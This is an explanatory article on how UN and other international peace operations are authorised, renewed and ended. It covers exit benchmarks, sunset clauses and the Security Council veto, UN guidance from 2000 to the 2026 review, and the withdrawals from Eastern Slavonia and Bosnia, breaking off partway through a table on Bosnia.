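# Exit benchmarks and end-state criteria for international administrations and peace operations

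## How international missions are authorised, renewed and ended

Peace operations are missions that the United Nations, or sometimes a regional body such as the African Union, sends to a country at war or recently out of one. Their soldiers, police and civilian staff watch ceasefires, protect civilians, train local police and help organise elections. In a few places, missions have run the government. The UN had 11 missions in the field on 31 March 2026, with more than 45,890 people in uniform, according to *Ensuring the Relevance of the United Nations In Peacekeeping Operations* (2026), a brief from the Indian think tank CLAWS.

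All of these missions are meant to be temporary, but while some leave within two years, others stay for decades. The force that watches the ceasefire line between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights dates from 1974, and the UN Security Council renewed it again in June 2026 (UN News, *Security Council extends critical stabilisation force in Syria*, 2026). Exit benchmarks and end-state criteria are attempts to state in advance what a mission must achieve before it can leave. The UN began to write guidance on them only after 2000. How much these criteria matter depends on who has the power to start, continue and end a mission.

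### Three kinds of mission

A peacekeeping operation has soldiers or police, deploys with the consent of the main parties to the conflict, and is funded by compulsory contributions from UN member states. The Golan force is the older type, which stands between two armies and reports violations. Since the end of the Cold War, the Council has given many operations a much longer list of tasks, including disarming militias and reforming courts.

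A special political mission is mainly civilian. Its staff mediate, advise and monitor, and it often takes over when a peacekeeping operation closes, as happened in Sierra Leone and Haiti. The UN funds it from its regular budget. Caplan, Gledhill and Meiske write in *Peacekeeping Operations* that Council members may hesitate to create political missions because of this funding and because the missions demand the Council's continuing attention.

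A transitional administration is an outside body that temporarily holds governing powers over a territory. Kosovo is the best-known example. From June 1999 the head of the UN mission there held political, executive and legislative powers, as BISI's *UNMIK's Diminished Role* recounts. The UN also counts this mission as a peacekeeping operation, so the categories overlap. Other peacekeeping missions leave an existing government in place when they end, but a transitional administration has to hand its powers to someone, and the parties may still disagree about who that should be.

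### Who has to agree

According to UN Peacekeeping, the procedure for a new mission begins with consultations among the possible host government, the other parties on the ground and the states that might send troops. The UN Secretary-General usually sends an assessment team, then reports to the Security Council with options and estimated costs. If the Council goes ahead, it adopts a resolution that sets the mission's size and its mandate (its authority and tasks), usually for a limited period. *Role of the Security Council*, a page from the UN's mine-clearance service, UNMAS, lists four things the Council considers beforehand, and how the mission would end is not one of them. The four are whether a ceasefire holds, whether there is a clear political goal, whether a precise mandate is possible, and whether UN staff would be reasonably safe.

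The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) are permanent and hold a veto. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a resolution on a mission needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. By long practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a mission can abstain without blocking it (Galbraith, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, 2015). Some political missions are authorised through an exchange of letters between the Council's president and the Secretary-General instead of a resolution. The UN's office for Central Africa obtained a mandate until August 2027 this way (UN Security Council Secretariat Branch, *Reporting and mandate cycles*, 2025).

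A UN mission needs the consent of the warring parties as well as a Security Council vote before it can deploy, and CFR Education's *What Is Peacekeeping?* treats the two as equal hurdles. Host-state consent, the agreement of the country's government to the mission's presence, must last as long as the mission does. A government that wants peacekeepers out can therefore force the issue without first winning support in the Council. Eritrea placed so many restrictions on the UN force along its border with Ethiopia that the force could barely function, and the Council ended it in 2008. Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records that UN missions left Mali, Sudan and Iraq over the three years to March 2026, a period when several host governments were calling for such departures.

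The UN has no army, so it relies on soldiers and police from member states and pays those states $1,448 a month for each person. A contributing government can withdraw its personnel for reasons unrelated to the host country. Nigeria did so after its deployment in Sierra Leone became an issue in Nigerian politics in 1999, and the West African regional force that depended on Nigerian soldiers eventually withdrew.

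Finally, missions depend on member states for funding. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, approves each peacekeeping budget yearly and divides the bill by a formula that takes account of national wealth. UNSOH's *Budget gaps threaten global peace efforts* describes payment as a legal obligation, but the United States, which is responsible for roughly 27 percent of the peacekeeping budget, was behind on much of its share in 2025. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* puts the shortfall at about $2.067 billion against a budget of $5.261 billion.

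According to *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*, in the newsletter casquebleu, troops and police account for about 46 percent of mission budgets, running costs for 28 percent and civilian staff for 26 percent. Salaries and fuel are hard to cut at short notice, so most of the saving in a budget cut has to come from sending troops home. In October 2025 the Secretary-General ordered missions to cut spending by 15 percent, which led them to repatriate about a quarter of their uniformed personnel. Only the Security Council can change a mandate and only the General Assembly can cut a budget, but the Secretary-General needed no vote in either body because the troop figure in a Council resolution is a maximum, not a minimum.

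Each of the four parties can thus end or weaken a mission by withdrawing its contribution. A veto or an expulsion is public, and it is clear which state is responsible. When states fail to pay their share or supply troops, the mandate can remain formally in force while the mission has too few people to carry it out.

### What happens if nobody decides

Every mandate has a default rule that determines what happens to the mission's authority if the Council takes no new decision. Some mandates have a sunset clause, under which the authority lapses on a stated date unless the Council renews it, while others continue until the Council revokes them. The Golan force's mandate has a sunset clause and currently runs until 31 December 2026, but Kosovo's has none. Galbraith cites the legal scholar David Caron, who concluded that resolutions without such a clause stay in force until the Council acts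 again.

Both cases require nine votes and no veto, but a different side has to find those votes in each.

| | Authority lapses unless renewed | Authority continues until revoked |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council cannot agree | The mission ends | The mission stays |
| Who needs nine votes and no veto | Those who want it to stay | Those who want it to go |
| What one permanent member can do alone | End the mission | Keep the mission |
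| What any seven members can do by withholding their votes | End the mission | Keep the mission |

When a mission's mandate has no expiry date, it continues until the Security Council votes to end it, so one permanent member can keep it running even if the other fourteen members want it closed. Caron calls this the "reverse veto". Two recent disputes show how much it matters whether a mandate expires. In August 2025 the United States signalled that it would veto the renewal of the UN force in Lebanon unless the text set a final date. Most other members seem to have preferred to go by conditions on the ground, but the Council gave the force one last term, to the end of 2026. The United States also wants the mission in Kosovo closed, but Russia and China oppose this, as Sufaj (2026) reported from the Council's October debate in *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*, and the mission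 is still there. American influence on the Council is about the same in both cases. The Lebanon mandate would have expired if the United States had vetoed its renewal, whereas closing the Kosovo mission takes a new decision that Russia or China can veto.

A sunset clause also affects a mission long before the mandate expires. Mission leaders who need a renewal every six or twelve months have reason to listen to whichever permanent member is least happy with them, a point Galbraith makes about anyone to whom the Council delegates power. Each renewal is also an occasion to bargain over tasks, troop numbers and dates. The Council renewed eight peacekeeping operations and five political missions in 2025, and five of those thirteen votes were not unanimous.

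Other rules are possible between automatic expiry and lasting until revoked. Galbraith studies what she calls a trigger termination, a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. The clause sets out who may do so, what standard they must apply, and how long the ending takes. Under the 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, any state in the nuclear deal could declare that it believed another party had seriously broken its commitments, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted otherwise. In 1993, Caron had suggested instead that a special majority of the Council could end a resolution over a permanent member's objection. The Council has almost never used triggers, and Galbraith's examples concern sanctions, not peacekeepers. Still, they show that drafters choose whether a resolution expires by itself or lasts until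 revoked, and that they could tie its ending to a condition.

### The vocabulary of leaving

Most missions have their conditions written elsewhere, in plans and reports, in terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose the Council sends a mission to rebuild a country's police force, which collapsed in a civil war.

An end date is a calendar date on which the mission must stop, such as 31 December of its third year, whatever the conditions are by then. An end state is the situation that should exist before the mission leaves, such as a police force that keeps order without foreign help and that people are willing to use. Planners can't observe such a situation directly, so they divide it into benchmarks, which are stated standards for judging progress towards it. One benchmark might be that the national police patrol every province on their own, and another that the public relies on them. An indicator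 is a measurable sign of whether the country has met a benchmark.

The choice of indicator can determine whether a mission appears ready to leave. Suppose a mission aims to train 5,000 police officers and reaches that target by the third year. The number trained is an output indicator, which measures what the mission or the government did. Now suppose household surveys find that the share of the past year's crime victims who went to the police rose from 20% before the training to 22% afterwards. This share is an outcome indicator, which measures what changed for the population. The mission can leave if it is judged on officers trained, even though it has achieved very little as measured by the surveys.

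Outputs are tempting because the mission controls them and can count them from its own files, whereas a survey of outcomes is slow, costs money and may pick up changes that the mission did not cause. Outcome indicators also need careful wording. A rise in reported crimes, for example, could mean that people trust the police more or that there is more crime. Asking what share of victims went to the police avoids that problem, but only if victims will talk to the surveyors.

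Caplan and colleagues describe benchmarking as a way to evaluate how far an operation has met its objectives. They report that the Council's own benchmarks mostly fall into five areas: political dialogue and elections, security, governance and the rule of law, human rights, and the reach of the state's authority across its territory. Council members read the same benchmarks differently according to their interests, and Security Council Report finds that in some cases they have consulted such assessments but then decided on political grounds. The Council must also vote to extend a mandate that would otherwise lapse, even if a benchmark is unmet, or to end one that would otherwise continue, even if everyone agrees that the country has met the benchmark.

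### The routes out

The UN calls the process of reducing a mission, handing over its tasks and closing it a transition. Drawdown, the reduction of staff and troops, comes before closure. The mission then shuts its field offices and disposes of its vehicles and records. Caplan and colleagues calculate that 42 percent of the UN peacekeeping operations that ended between 1947 and 2018 had another operation in the same country by the following month, although their data do not show whether the second was a planned successor.

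Missions come to this point by six main routes, and more than one can be at work in the same case.

- The mission completes its task and leaves, as the UN operation in Mozambique did soon after the elections of late 1994.
- A date arrives that the Council or a peace agreement fixed beforehand; the agreement for Eastern Slavonia, in Croatia, gave the UN administration there twelve months, with the option of twelve more.
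- The task fails and the Council gives up on it, as in Somalia in 1995.
- The host government withdraws its consent, as Chad did in 2010 while the Council still thought civilians there needed protection.
- A permanent member blocks renewal, as China did in 1999 to the mission in Macedonia, apparently because Macedonia had opened diplomatic relations with Taiwan.
- The money runs out, and the mission loses patrols, bases and troops until it can no longer do what its mandate requires.

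## UN guidance on ending missions, from 2000 to 2026

### Elections as the exit

Before the UN had written guidance on when to leave a country, it usually left after an election. A mission would monitor a ceasefire, disarm the fighters, supervise a national vote and then leave. The United Nations' *Security Council Discusses Exit Strategies for Peacekeeping Operations* (2000) reports that Bangladesh's representative, Anwarul Karim Chowdhury, called this the typical pattern in a Security Council debate in November 2000. An election is an attractive endpoint because it has a date, everyone can tell whether it took place, and it produces a government to which the mission can hand over.

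Angola showed the weakness of this approach. The government and the rebel movement UNITA made peace in 1991, and a small UN observer mission was to monitor the peace through elections in September 1992. Neither side had fully disbanded its army by then. When UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, came second in the presidential vote, he rejected the result and went back to war within weeks. The fighting continued, with interruptions, until Savimbi's death in 2002.

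The UN sent some 20,000 people to Cambodia, and about 90 percent of registered voters took part in the election of May 1993. A royalist party won the most seats, but the Cambodian People's Party still controlled most of the army, the police and the provincial administration, and it forced its way into a joint government. The UN mission left within months. In July 1997 the People's Party leader, Hun Sen, overthrew his co-premier by force.

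In both countries, the side that lost the vote still had soldiers. Mozambique put off its election by a year, to October 1994, while the two armies demobilised, and the peace held after the UN left. France's ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, told the Council in 2000 that the handling of former fighters had been crucial to the success in Mozambique and to the failures in Angola.

The practice continued despite these lessons. Levitte also recommended the UN mission in the Central African Republic as an example to learn from. The Council had extended the mission to secure legislative and presidential elections, then replaced it with a small support office in February 2000. Soldiers attempted a coup in May 2001, and a former army chief, François Bozizé, seized power in March 2003.

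### The Brahimi report and the Dutch debate

In August 2000 a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, published a review of UN peace operations commissioned by Secretary-General Kofi Annan. The Brahimi report called for "clear, credible and achievable mandates". It also proposed giving mission heads a little money for quick local projects in the first year, and paying for the demobilisation of fighters at the start of a mission from the compulsory peacekeeping budget. These changes would help a mission finish its work, but the panel did not specifically address how the Security Council should decide that the work was finished.

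Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador, pointed out this gap as Council president in November 2000. He wrote to Annan that the Council had several times closed a mission or cut its military component, and the country had then stayed unstable or fallen back into violence. He called a debate for 15 November, titled "No exit without strategy", in which 34 speakers took part.

Several of them wanted goals, not calendars, to decide. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, warned against confusing exit strategies with exit deadlines, because warlords who know the date can simply wait for it. Argentina's Arnoldo Listre agreed but saw a difficulty. A mission that watches a ceasefire or a disputed border has a fairly clear finishing point, whereas one that builds courts and public services may never reach a moment when anyone can say that the goal has been met. (Twenty-five years later the United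 States took the other side of this argument and insisted on a final date for the UN force in Lebanon.)

Van Walsum doubted that the Council could always wait for its conditions to be met, since a peace can collapse while peacekeepers are deployed. He thought the Council also needed to study how to limit the damage when it had to withdraw anyway. Egypt's representative said that the Council had ended the missions in Somalia and Rwanda to suit its members' political interests. If that is right, a better strategy would not have kept those missions in place.

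### "No exit without strategy"

The Council asked Annan for a report, which he delivered in April 2001 under the title of the debate. The United Nations' *No exit without strategy* (2001) was the first full UN statement of when a mission should close. Annan distinguished three situations in which the Council might close or substantially change a mission: success, failure, and partial success.

Success means a self-sustaining peace. Two states have reached it when they have agreed on a settlement, respect each other's independence and territory, and recognise a common border. It is harder to tell whether a country has reached it after a civil war. Annan expected some conflict to remain, but he wanted people to be able to settle it peacefully through the institutions of a sovereign state and, as a rule, with broad participation in government.

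Annan named three objectives that had often led to this result: security, working political institutions, and economic and social recovery. The work under them includes a representative police force, mine clearance, election law, roads, microcredit and jobs for demobilised soldiers. A mission that had to complete the whole list would hardly ever leave, and Annan did not rank the items or say which ones a country could do without.

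He did explain what makes the task easier or harder. The more numerous and hostile the factions, the more outside help and authority a peace process needs. A country with an educated population can rebuild sooner than one that was poor before the war. Neighbouring states have to stop supporting the fighting. Above all, according to the United Nations report, there should be a comprehensive peace settlement that deals with the causes of the war. With such a settlement, observers and some practical help may be enough, as in El Salvador. Without one, the Council may need to authorise force or, as in Kosovo, have an outside body govern for a time.

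Annan conceded that a full strategy of this kind is sometimes out of reach. If the parties will accept only a ceasefire, the UN should still take the chance to reduce the suffering. He gave the force on the Golan Heights as an example of a long stabilising presence, suited to a place where no political solution is in sight. Such a mission has no end state of its own, because its departure depends on a settlement that others have to negotiate.

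In Somalia and Angola, the Council concluded that closing the failed missions was the only course left. Annan accepted its reasoning that outsiders cannot impose reconciliation and that peacekeepers are the wrong instrument when the parties are set on war. He added that the Council remains responsible for the country after it withdraws the troops and should look for other means, such as mediation, pressure from influential governments or a regional force. He also said that humanitarian agencies should keep working where it is safe.

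Most of the hard cases lie in between, and for these Annan suggested asking whether the mission has improved people's lives, whether the country is better off than it would have been without it, and whether the gains would survive a withdrawal. He thought the argument for staying was very strong if the alternative was renewed fighting and the mission still had a fair chance of making progress. Supporters of almost any mission can argue that it meets this test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

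An annex sets out questions for the Council at three points in a mission's life. A selection, in paraphrase:

| When writing the mandate | At each review | When considering withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| By what criteria will the Council judge success? | Is progress satisfactory, and will it continue? | Can the gains last once the mission has gone? |
| Why have the parties agreed to the mission? | Do the parties and the troop contributors still support it? | What do the parties and the troop contributors think? |
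| If success depends on voluntary funds, will they arrive in time? | Are donors still paying for the voluntary parts? | Could a successor mission build on the gains, and does it have assured funding? |
| Could a party that turns out to be losing an election go back to war? | Was the original timetable realistic? | If results are mixed, what are the costs and benefits of staying and of leaving? |

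The question about a party that is losing an election fits Angola in 1992 almost exactly, and if the Council had asked it then, it might have insisted on disarmament before the vote. But none of the questions has a threshold, so governments can answer them differently for the same country. Chowdhury had called Haiti a failure in the November debate, for example, while Annan credited the UN's operations there with helping to restore the elected government's authority.

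Annan acknowledged past mistakes in Rwanda and Bosnia. In Rwanda in 1994, the Council sharply cut its mission when it could have reinforced it, and neither the Council nor the UN Secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff) stopped the genocide once its scale was known. He estimated that the 5,000 extra troops that might have prevented or halted the killing would have cost $500 million a year; humanitarian aid to Rwanda and the region afterwards cost more than $4.5 billion. In Bosnia, governments that could not agree on stronger action sent peacekeepers into a war unsuited to peacekeeping. Sending peacekeepers for this reason may relieve political pressure for a while, but the mission is then bound to fail.

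His other example was the force in Macedonia, which watched the country's borders until 1999, when it closed because China vetoed its renewal. By 2001 armed groups with bases in Kosovo were causing trouble in the border area, and Annan thought this might not have happened if even a reduced force had stayed. He presented the closure as an exit without a strategy, but the other Council members could not have prevented it by answering the questions in the annex.

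Annan pressed member states hardest on funding. States must pay for peacekeepers, but much of what allows peacekeepers to leave, such as training for local officials or work for former fighters, depended on voluntary donations. These often came late or never came, and a mission planned to perform many functions ended up performing only one. Annan asked Council members to use their influence with donors and to hold a thorough and frank discussion, with troop contributors present, whenever a mandate was about to expire or someone called for a mission to close.

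The UN Security Council replied in September 2001 with its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2001). Council members acknowledged that a good exit strategy starts with a good entrance strategy, and agreed that missions need milestones. They called the successful completion of the mandate "a major criterion" for withdrawal, which allows for other criteria. The Council also wrote that it "undertakes to give consideration" to Annan's questions in its deliberations, but it did not promise to answer them, publish its answers or keep a mission in place if the answers were bad.

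### From benchmarks to transition calendars

The Council took up the subject again in 2010 because host governments had started asking missions to leave. *UN Peacekeeping Transitions* (Boutellis, 2012) lists requests from Burundi in 2005, Eritrea in 2008, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in November 2009 and Chad in January 2010. France organised a Council debate in February 2010, and in the resulting statement the Council committed to improving its strategies for ending or reconfiguring missions. Members called for mandates that state the desired outcome and set benchmarks the Council can easily monitor. Turkey wanted a shared idea of the end state and argued that security should not be the only benchmark. Members disagreed more about how much a mission should do. Turkey and Britain wanted peacebuilding to be an aim from the first day, whereas Russia wanted to leave economic and social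 work to the UN's specialised agencies and to donors.

Events in Chad tested the statement within the year. The Council had endorsed benchmarks for the exit of its mission there, and Chad had not met them when its government asked the peacekeepers to leave. The Council adopted new benchmarks that measured whether the government could protect civilians itself. UN and Chadian negotiators had worked out a gradual handover of that task through May 2011, but the Council rejected that schedule and closed the mission on 31 December 2010. Boutellis warned in 2012 that the Council's general debates on transitions could become disconnected from its decisions on particular countries.

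In 2010 the UN Secretariat published *Monitoring Peace Consolidation*, a guide for staff on choosing benchmarks and indicators and collecting data for them. Missions had by then used benchmarks for several years, starting in Sierra Leone. In 2013 the UN adopted policies on transitions and on joint planning, which divided responsibilities between headquarters and the field and set out what every plan must contain. This history comes from *Transitions in United Nations peace operations*, a report by Secretary-General António Guterres (United Nations, 2022). Guterres adds that the Security Council, which had earlier asked mostly for benchmarks, began to ask routinely for exit strategies well before a drawdown.

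In 2015 a second independent review, the High-Level Independent Panel on Peace Operations, found that missions still moved awkwardly from one phase to the next. It wanted the UN to introduce tasks in sequence and to shift more easily between peacekeeping operations and political missions. Sequencing addressed a weakness in Annan's scheme, which listed many objectives without putting them in order.

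Guterres's planning directive of February 2019 added a timetable for withdrawal. Early planning produces a road map long before the mission prepares to leave. An active phase begins about 24 months before the probable withdrawal, with detailed plans for finishing the mission's tasks, closing its programmes and funding the work that continues afterwards. This schedule only works if planners know the probable date two years ahead, and Chad's government and the Council had allowed less than one year.

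In September 2021 the Council set out its approach in Resolution 2594, which defines a transition as a process that builds towards a new strategy, footprint and capacity for the UN in a country, in support of peacebuilding and national ownership. Reporting to the Council under this resolution in June 2022, Guterres called a transition a "strategic repositioning" as opposed to a handover of tasks. Annan's standard of success in 2001 was whether people in the country could settle their conflicts without violence, whereas the 2021 definition describes what happens to the UN's own presence. A transition can therefore be complete while the country is still in serious trouble, and Guterres expected the problems in many host countries to outlast the missions.

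Guinea-Bissau, one of the cases in his report, is an example. The Council approved a phased drawdown of the political mission there: first support for the 2019 elections, then the closure of regional offices, and finally the transfer of tasks to other UN bodies and partners. West African governments had to step in to resolve a dispute over the presidential run-off in December 2019. Security and human rights deteriorated, but the mission still closed on schedule on 31 December 2020. The UN's follow-on programme for 2022 to 2026 was about $321 million short of the roughly $540 million it needed.

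Guterres called this drop in money after a mission leaves a "funding cliff" and treated it as a major risk to the host country, two decades after Annan had asked member states to close the same gap. In Darfur, in western Sudan, the physical handover also went badly. People looted bases that the joint UN and African Union mission had handed over, and violence and mass looting at its main logistics base drove out the remaining staff in December 2021. The plans had been careful by UN standards. They included joint work between the mission and civilian agencies, and workshops to pass on what staff had learned.

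### The 2026 review

In September 2024 the member states asked Guterres to review every form of peace operation. He submitted the *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*, with 47 recommendations and commitments, on 20 August 2026. According to the review, it is the first with a mandate to cover all peacekeeping operations and all special political missions together. Its guiding principles include "clear political end states agreed in the Security Council". This principle is narrower than Annan's list, because a political end state need not include microcredit or roads. It also makes the Council responsible for defining the end state.

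The recommended mandates are correspondingly modest. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* (2026) explains that they would concentrate on political and security tasks, with time-bound objectives and matching resources. A deadline for an objective differs from an end date for the mission, since the Council can extend the mission if the objective is late. But time-bound objectives bring timetables back into guidance that began, in the 2000 debate, with warnings against them.

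Guterres proposes formal agreements between host states, the Council and the Secretariat that would set out each party's obligations and the mission's purpose. He presented the review on 26 August at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*, where he also called for consultations that include troop contributors and lead to a shared view of what a mission can achieve over its whole life. A formal agreement could give a government reason to raise concerns before it reaches the point of expelling a mission. However, the Africa-based Institute for Security Studies finds that the review does not adequately address what it calls the "crisis of consent". It reports doubts about prioritizing the host government's interests, and host governments have already gained a greater say over missions.

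On transitions, the Secretariat is to give the Council regular, frank assessments and offer exit strategies that it plans early and keeps up to date. Other UN agencies would run more of the programmes during the mission, so that the mission has less to hand over at the end. Guterres also wants the UN to send peacekeepers only where there is a peace agreement or at least a robust ceasefire.

He gave the Assembly two reasons to doubt that clear end states will follow. Comprehensive peace agreements, which Annan had treated as the most important condition for success, have become less common, and the share of conflicts that end in any peace agreement is the lowest in decades. Member states also agree much less than they once did on what a mission should do and what counts as success. The Council can still agree on wording for an end state, but it may have to be vague enough for members to read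 it in opposite ways.

Eugene Chen, a former UN official, is harsher. In *A Start, Not an End*, Chen (2026) reads the review as a defence of existing approaches that blames missions' difficulties on weak political and financial support from member states. The review contains no timelines and no process for following up its recommendations. Guterres issued it a few months before the end of his term, and his successor, who takes office in January 2027, may have other priorities. The Institute for Security Studies thinks a change of leadership partly explains why the UN carried out so little of the 2015 panel's report.

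### Whom the guidance binds

The texts differ a good deal in who issued them and who has to act on them.

| Text | Issued by | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Brahimi report, 2000 | Independent panel | Nobody; it makes recommendations |
| *No exit without strategy*, April 2001 | Secretary-General | Nobody; it offers questions to the Council |
| Note of September 2001 | Security Council | Council members, who undertake to consider the questions |
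| Statement of February 2010 | Security Council | Council members, who commit to better strategies |
| Benchmarking guide, 2010 | Secretariat | Nobody; it advises staff |
| Transition and planning policies, 2013 | UN | UN staff |
| High-Level Panel report, 2015 | Independent panel | Nobody; it makes recommendations |
| Planning directive, 2019 | Secretary-General | UN staff |
| Resolution 2594, 2021 | Security Council | The Secretary-General, who had to report back |
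| Report on transitions, 2022 | Secretary-General | Nobody; it informs the Council |
| Review of peace operations, 2026 | Secretary-General | The Secretariat, for its own commitments |

None of these texts obliges the Council to keep a mission until it has met its conditions, or to close one that has met them. The Council's own three texts come closest. The 2001 note commits members only to considering Annan's questions, and even brief consideration is enough. Resolution 2594 has more formal weight, but the Council can depart from it in any later resolution. The guidance also does not change the voting rules, so a single veto can still end or prolong a mission, depending on whether the mission expires or continues by default, even if this conflicts with the benchmarks. The Council could bind itself only by writing the condition into the mandate of a particular mission, much like the trigger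 clauses in some sanctions resolutions.

The texts may still have changed what the Council asks for. By June 2022 it had asked every remaining peacekeeping operation with a broad mandate to start or step up its transition planning. The mandate renewals for the Central African Republic, Mali and South Sudan included such requests, although none of those missions was drawing down. With a transition plan, Council members at least know what they would interrupt by ending a mission early.

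Defenders of the guidance can also point to better planning inside the UN. Since 2014 a joint project of several UN departments has supported missions that are preparing to leave. Guterres reported in 2022 that one mission in Haiti had handed over to the next without a break in operations, despite unrest. He credited the new structures with making the UN better at transitions. This is the Secretariat's assessment of its own work, and it rests mostly on outputs such as adopted plans and offices opened on time. The empty budget lines in Guinea-Bissau and the looted bases in Darfur date from the same period, and they suggest that planning improved mainly in matters the Secretariat controls.

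It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from written policy. When Burundi's government asked the UN to reduce its peacekeeping force in November 2005, the UN had no transitions policy and no two-year calendar. The peacekeeping department asked the mission to find out what UN agencies in the country thought should come next, and they agreed on an office for human rights, justice, security reform and governance. The UN and the government agreed on the office's priorities for 2007 and 2008. The peacekeepers left by the end of 2006, and the office took over in January 2007. Boutellis describes the transition as smooth.

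## Eastern Slavonia, Bosnia and Afghanistan: withdrawal by a fixed date

By the time Richard Holbrooke warned the Security Council against exit deadlines in 2000, the United States had announced and missed two deadlines for withdrawing its troops from Bosnia. A UN administration in neighboring eastern Croatia, which began within weeks of the Bosnia mission, had closed on the last day its founding agreement allowed. In Afghanistan a generation later, American troops left four months after the agreed date, and the government they had supported fell before the last of them left.

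### Eastern Slavonia

Eastern Slavonia lies along the Danube, on Croatia's border with Serbia. Serb forces took it in 1991 and drove out much of its Croat population. By the autumn of 1995 it was the only part of Croatia that Serbs still held, because the Croatian army had recaptured the rest that year. One of the army's offensives, Operation Storm, retook the Krajina region, whose Serb population fled. Soon afterwards, in August, President Franjo Tudjman said on television that there would be "new storms and new thunders" if peaceful means failed, Transitions Online reported.

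Croatia could therefore threaten to take the region by force, at the risk of a war with Serbia. It distrusted the alternative, another UN mission. UN peacekeepers had been in the country since 1992, and Tudjman's government complained that they were freezing the front lines and so protecting Serb gains. Caplan and colleagues conclude that Croatia accepted the new mission only because it knew it would not stay indefinitely.

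The length of the mission was the last point to settle. Peter Galbraith, who mediated the talks as American ambassador to Croatia, says in the oral history *Ambassador Peter Galbraith* (2025) that Croatia wanted one year and the Serbs wanted two. Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, found the compromise. Article 1 of the agreement, reproduced in USIP's *The Erdut Agreement* (1995), provides for 12 months, extendable "at most" by another 12 if either party asks. The Serbs could get their second year by asking for it, and Croatia knew the latest date the mission could end before the first UN soldier arrived.

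Other deadlines in the agreement followed from the length of the mission. All forces except the UN's had to leave the region or disarm within 30 days of the UN deployment. The administration had to hold local elections at least 30 days before it closed, and foreign monitoring of human rights was to continue afterwards.

The UN mission in Eastern Slavonia opened on 15 January 1996 with full powers of government. By the end of May it had 5,349 soldiers, observers and police for about 130,000 residents, or one for every 24 people. The United Nations' *Brief Chronology* records that demilitarisation ran from 21 May to 20 June, and that the Serb forces removed or surrendered 93 tanks. More than 72,000 people voted in the elections of April 1997. The UN then cut its force to 2,385 troops by the end of August and to fewer than 800 military personnel by mid-November.

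Secretary-General Kofi Annan also used benchmarks within the fixed time limit. In June 1997 he proposed that Croatia take over most of the civil administration while the UN administrator kept the power to overrule it. Croatia would receive the remaining powers if it performed well. It could bring the handover forward by meeting the benchmarks, but under the agreement the handover could not be delayed past January 1998. The Council might have overridden that limit, though only against Croatia's wishes. According to the Croatian news agency Hina, Croatia's UN ambassador, Ivan Simonovic, nevertheless objected that the conditions were not specific enough and left room for arbitrary decisions.

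Three months before the mission was due to close, the results were poor. In his October report (United Nations, 1997), Annan wrote that Croatia had recently tried to go back on clear commitments. It wanted to use the 1991 census, instead of current voter lists, to set the Serb share of public posts. State television was showing inflammatory war footage every day just before the evening news. Annan did not think reintegration could yet sustain itself, but Croatia was pressing harder for the UN to leave.

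Croatia's conduct then improved. It adopted a national programme of reconciliation in October. In November it agreed to give Serb medical staff one-year contracts while they took the state examinations, and it began to carry out earlier agreements on schools. Annan's December report for the United Nations (1997) noted progress in practically every key area but also many unfinished tasks. Annan still found Croatia's record on Serb schooling unsatisfactory, and neither Serbs nor returning Croats trusted the mixed police force. Croatia had not removed the legal obstacles that kept Serbs from recovering their homes elsewhere in the country, and one county court had perhaps 4,000 cases to review before it could confirm amnesties. Annan wrote that some commitments could never have been completed in two years.

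He recommended closing on time anyway. The mission had fulfilled its main functions and was expensive, and other organisations would stay to watch Croatia's behaviour. He warned that without them there was a "clear risk" that the closure would look premature in retrospect. The Council approved 180 UN police monitors for up to nine more months.

It is hard to say how far the approaching date caused Croatia's late effort. Croatia wanted the mission gone and had reason to avoid giving anyone an argument for keeping it. Western governments had also told it repeatedly that closer ties depended on its treatment of minorities (Minnesota Daily, *U.N. mandate ends in last Serb-held area; Croatia takes it over*, 1998), and this pressure did not end with the mandate in January.

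The transfer on 15 January 1998 was peaceful, but accounts differ on whether the Serbs stayed. Peter Galbraith calls the region the only place in the former Yugoslavia where the ethnic group that lost control stayed. Human Rights Watch described a "silent exodus" in March 1999. It counted some 127,000 Serbs in the region at the start of the mission and fewer than 60,000 three years later. About 55,000 of the original group had fled there from other parts of Croatia, and between 17,000 and 21,000 of these had gone back to their home areas, which leaves at least 46,000 Serbs who went elsewhere.

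Many of them seem to have left after the UN did. Annan estimated in December 1997 that about 10 percent of the population had emigrated, and press reports put the number of Serbs at the handover at about 100,000. These rough figures from different sources imply a loss of some 40,000 people in little over a year. Human Rights Watch blamed discrimination over housing, pensions and citizenship more than violence. Galbraith's claim may still hold for the Serbs who had lived there before the war, since there were only about 72,000 of them, but it does not hold for the whole Serb population that the UN had governed.

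### Bosnia: two dates, then none

The Dayton peace agreement ended the war in Bosnia in late 1995, and NATO sent an Implementation Force, IFOR, to enforce its military terms. The agreement provided for a deployment of approximately one year. President Bill Clinton promised Americans the same, and officials added that the troops would be out by the end of 1996. Clinton needed such a promise at home because Congress only narrowly rejected attempts to bar funding for the deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bosnia Stabilization Force (SFOR) and U.S. Policy*.

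IFOR separated the armies and oversaw their demobilisation within the year, but the civilian side went badly. Few refugees had returned, indicted war criminals were free, and organisers had postponed the municipal elections because of voter registration fraud. Fearing that the peace would collapse, Clinton announced ten days after his re-election in November 1996 that American troops would join a second NATO force, SFOR, until June 1998.

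Thirteen months later Clinton gave up that date too. In the White House's *Statement by the President on Bosnia* (1997), he insisted that the first deadline had been sound, since IFOR had finished the task he had set it. He admitted that he had been wrong about the second, when he expected Bosnia's political and economic life to recover enough in 18 months to carry on without foreign troops. The next force would have "concrete benchmarks, not a deadline".

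| Announced | Promised end | American troops in Bosnia | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | After about one year | About 19,000 (Congressional Research Service) or 27,000 (Clinton) | End the suffering, stabilise Europe, keep US leadership in NATO |
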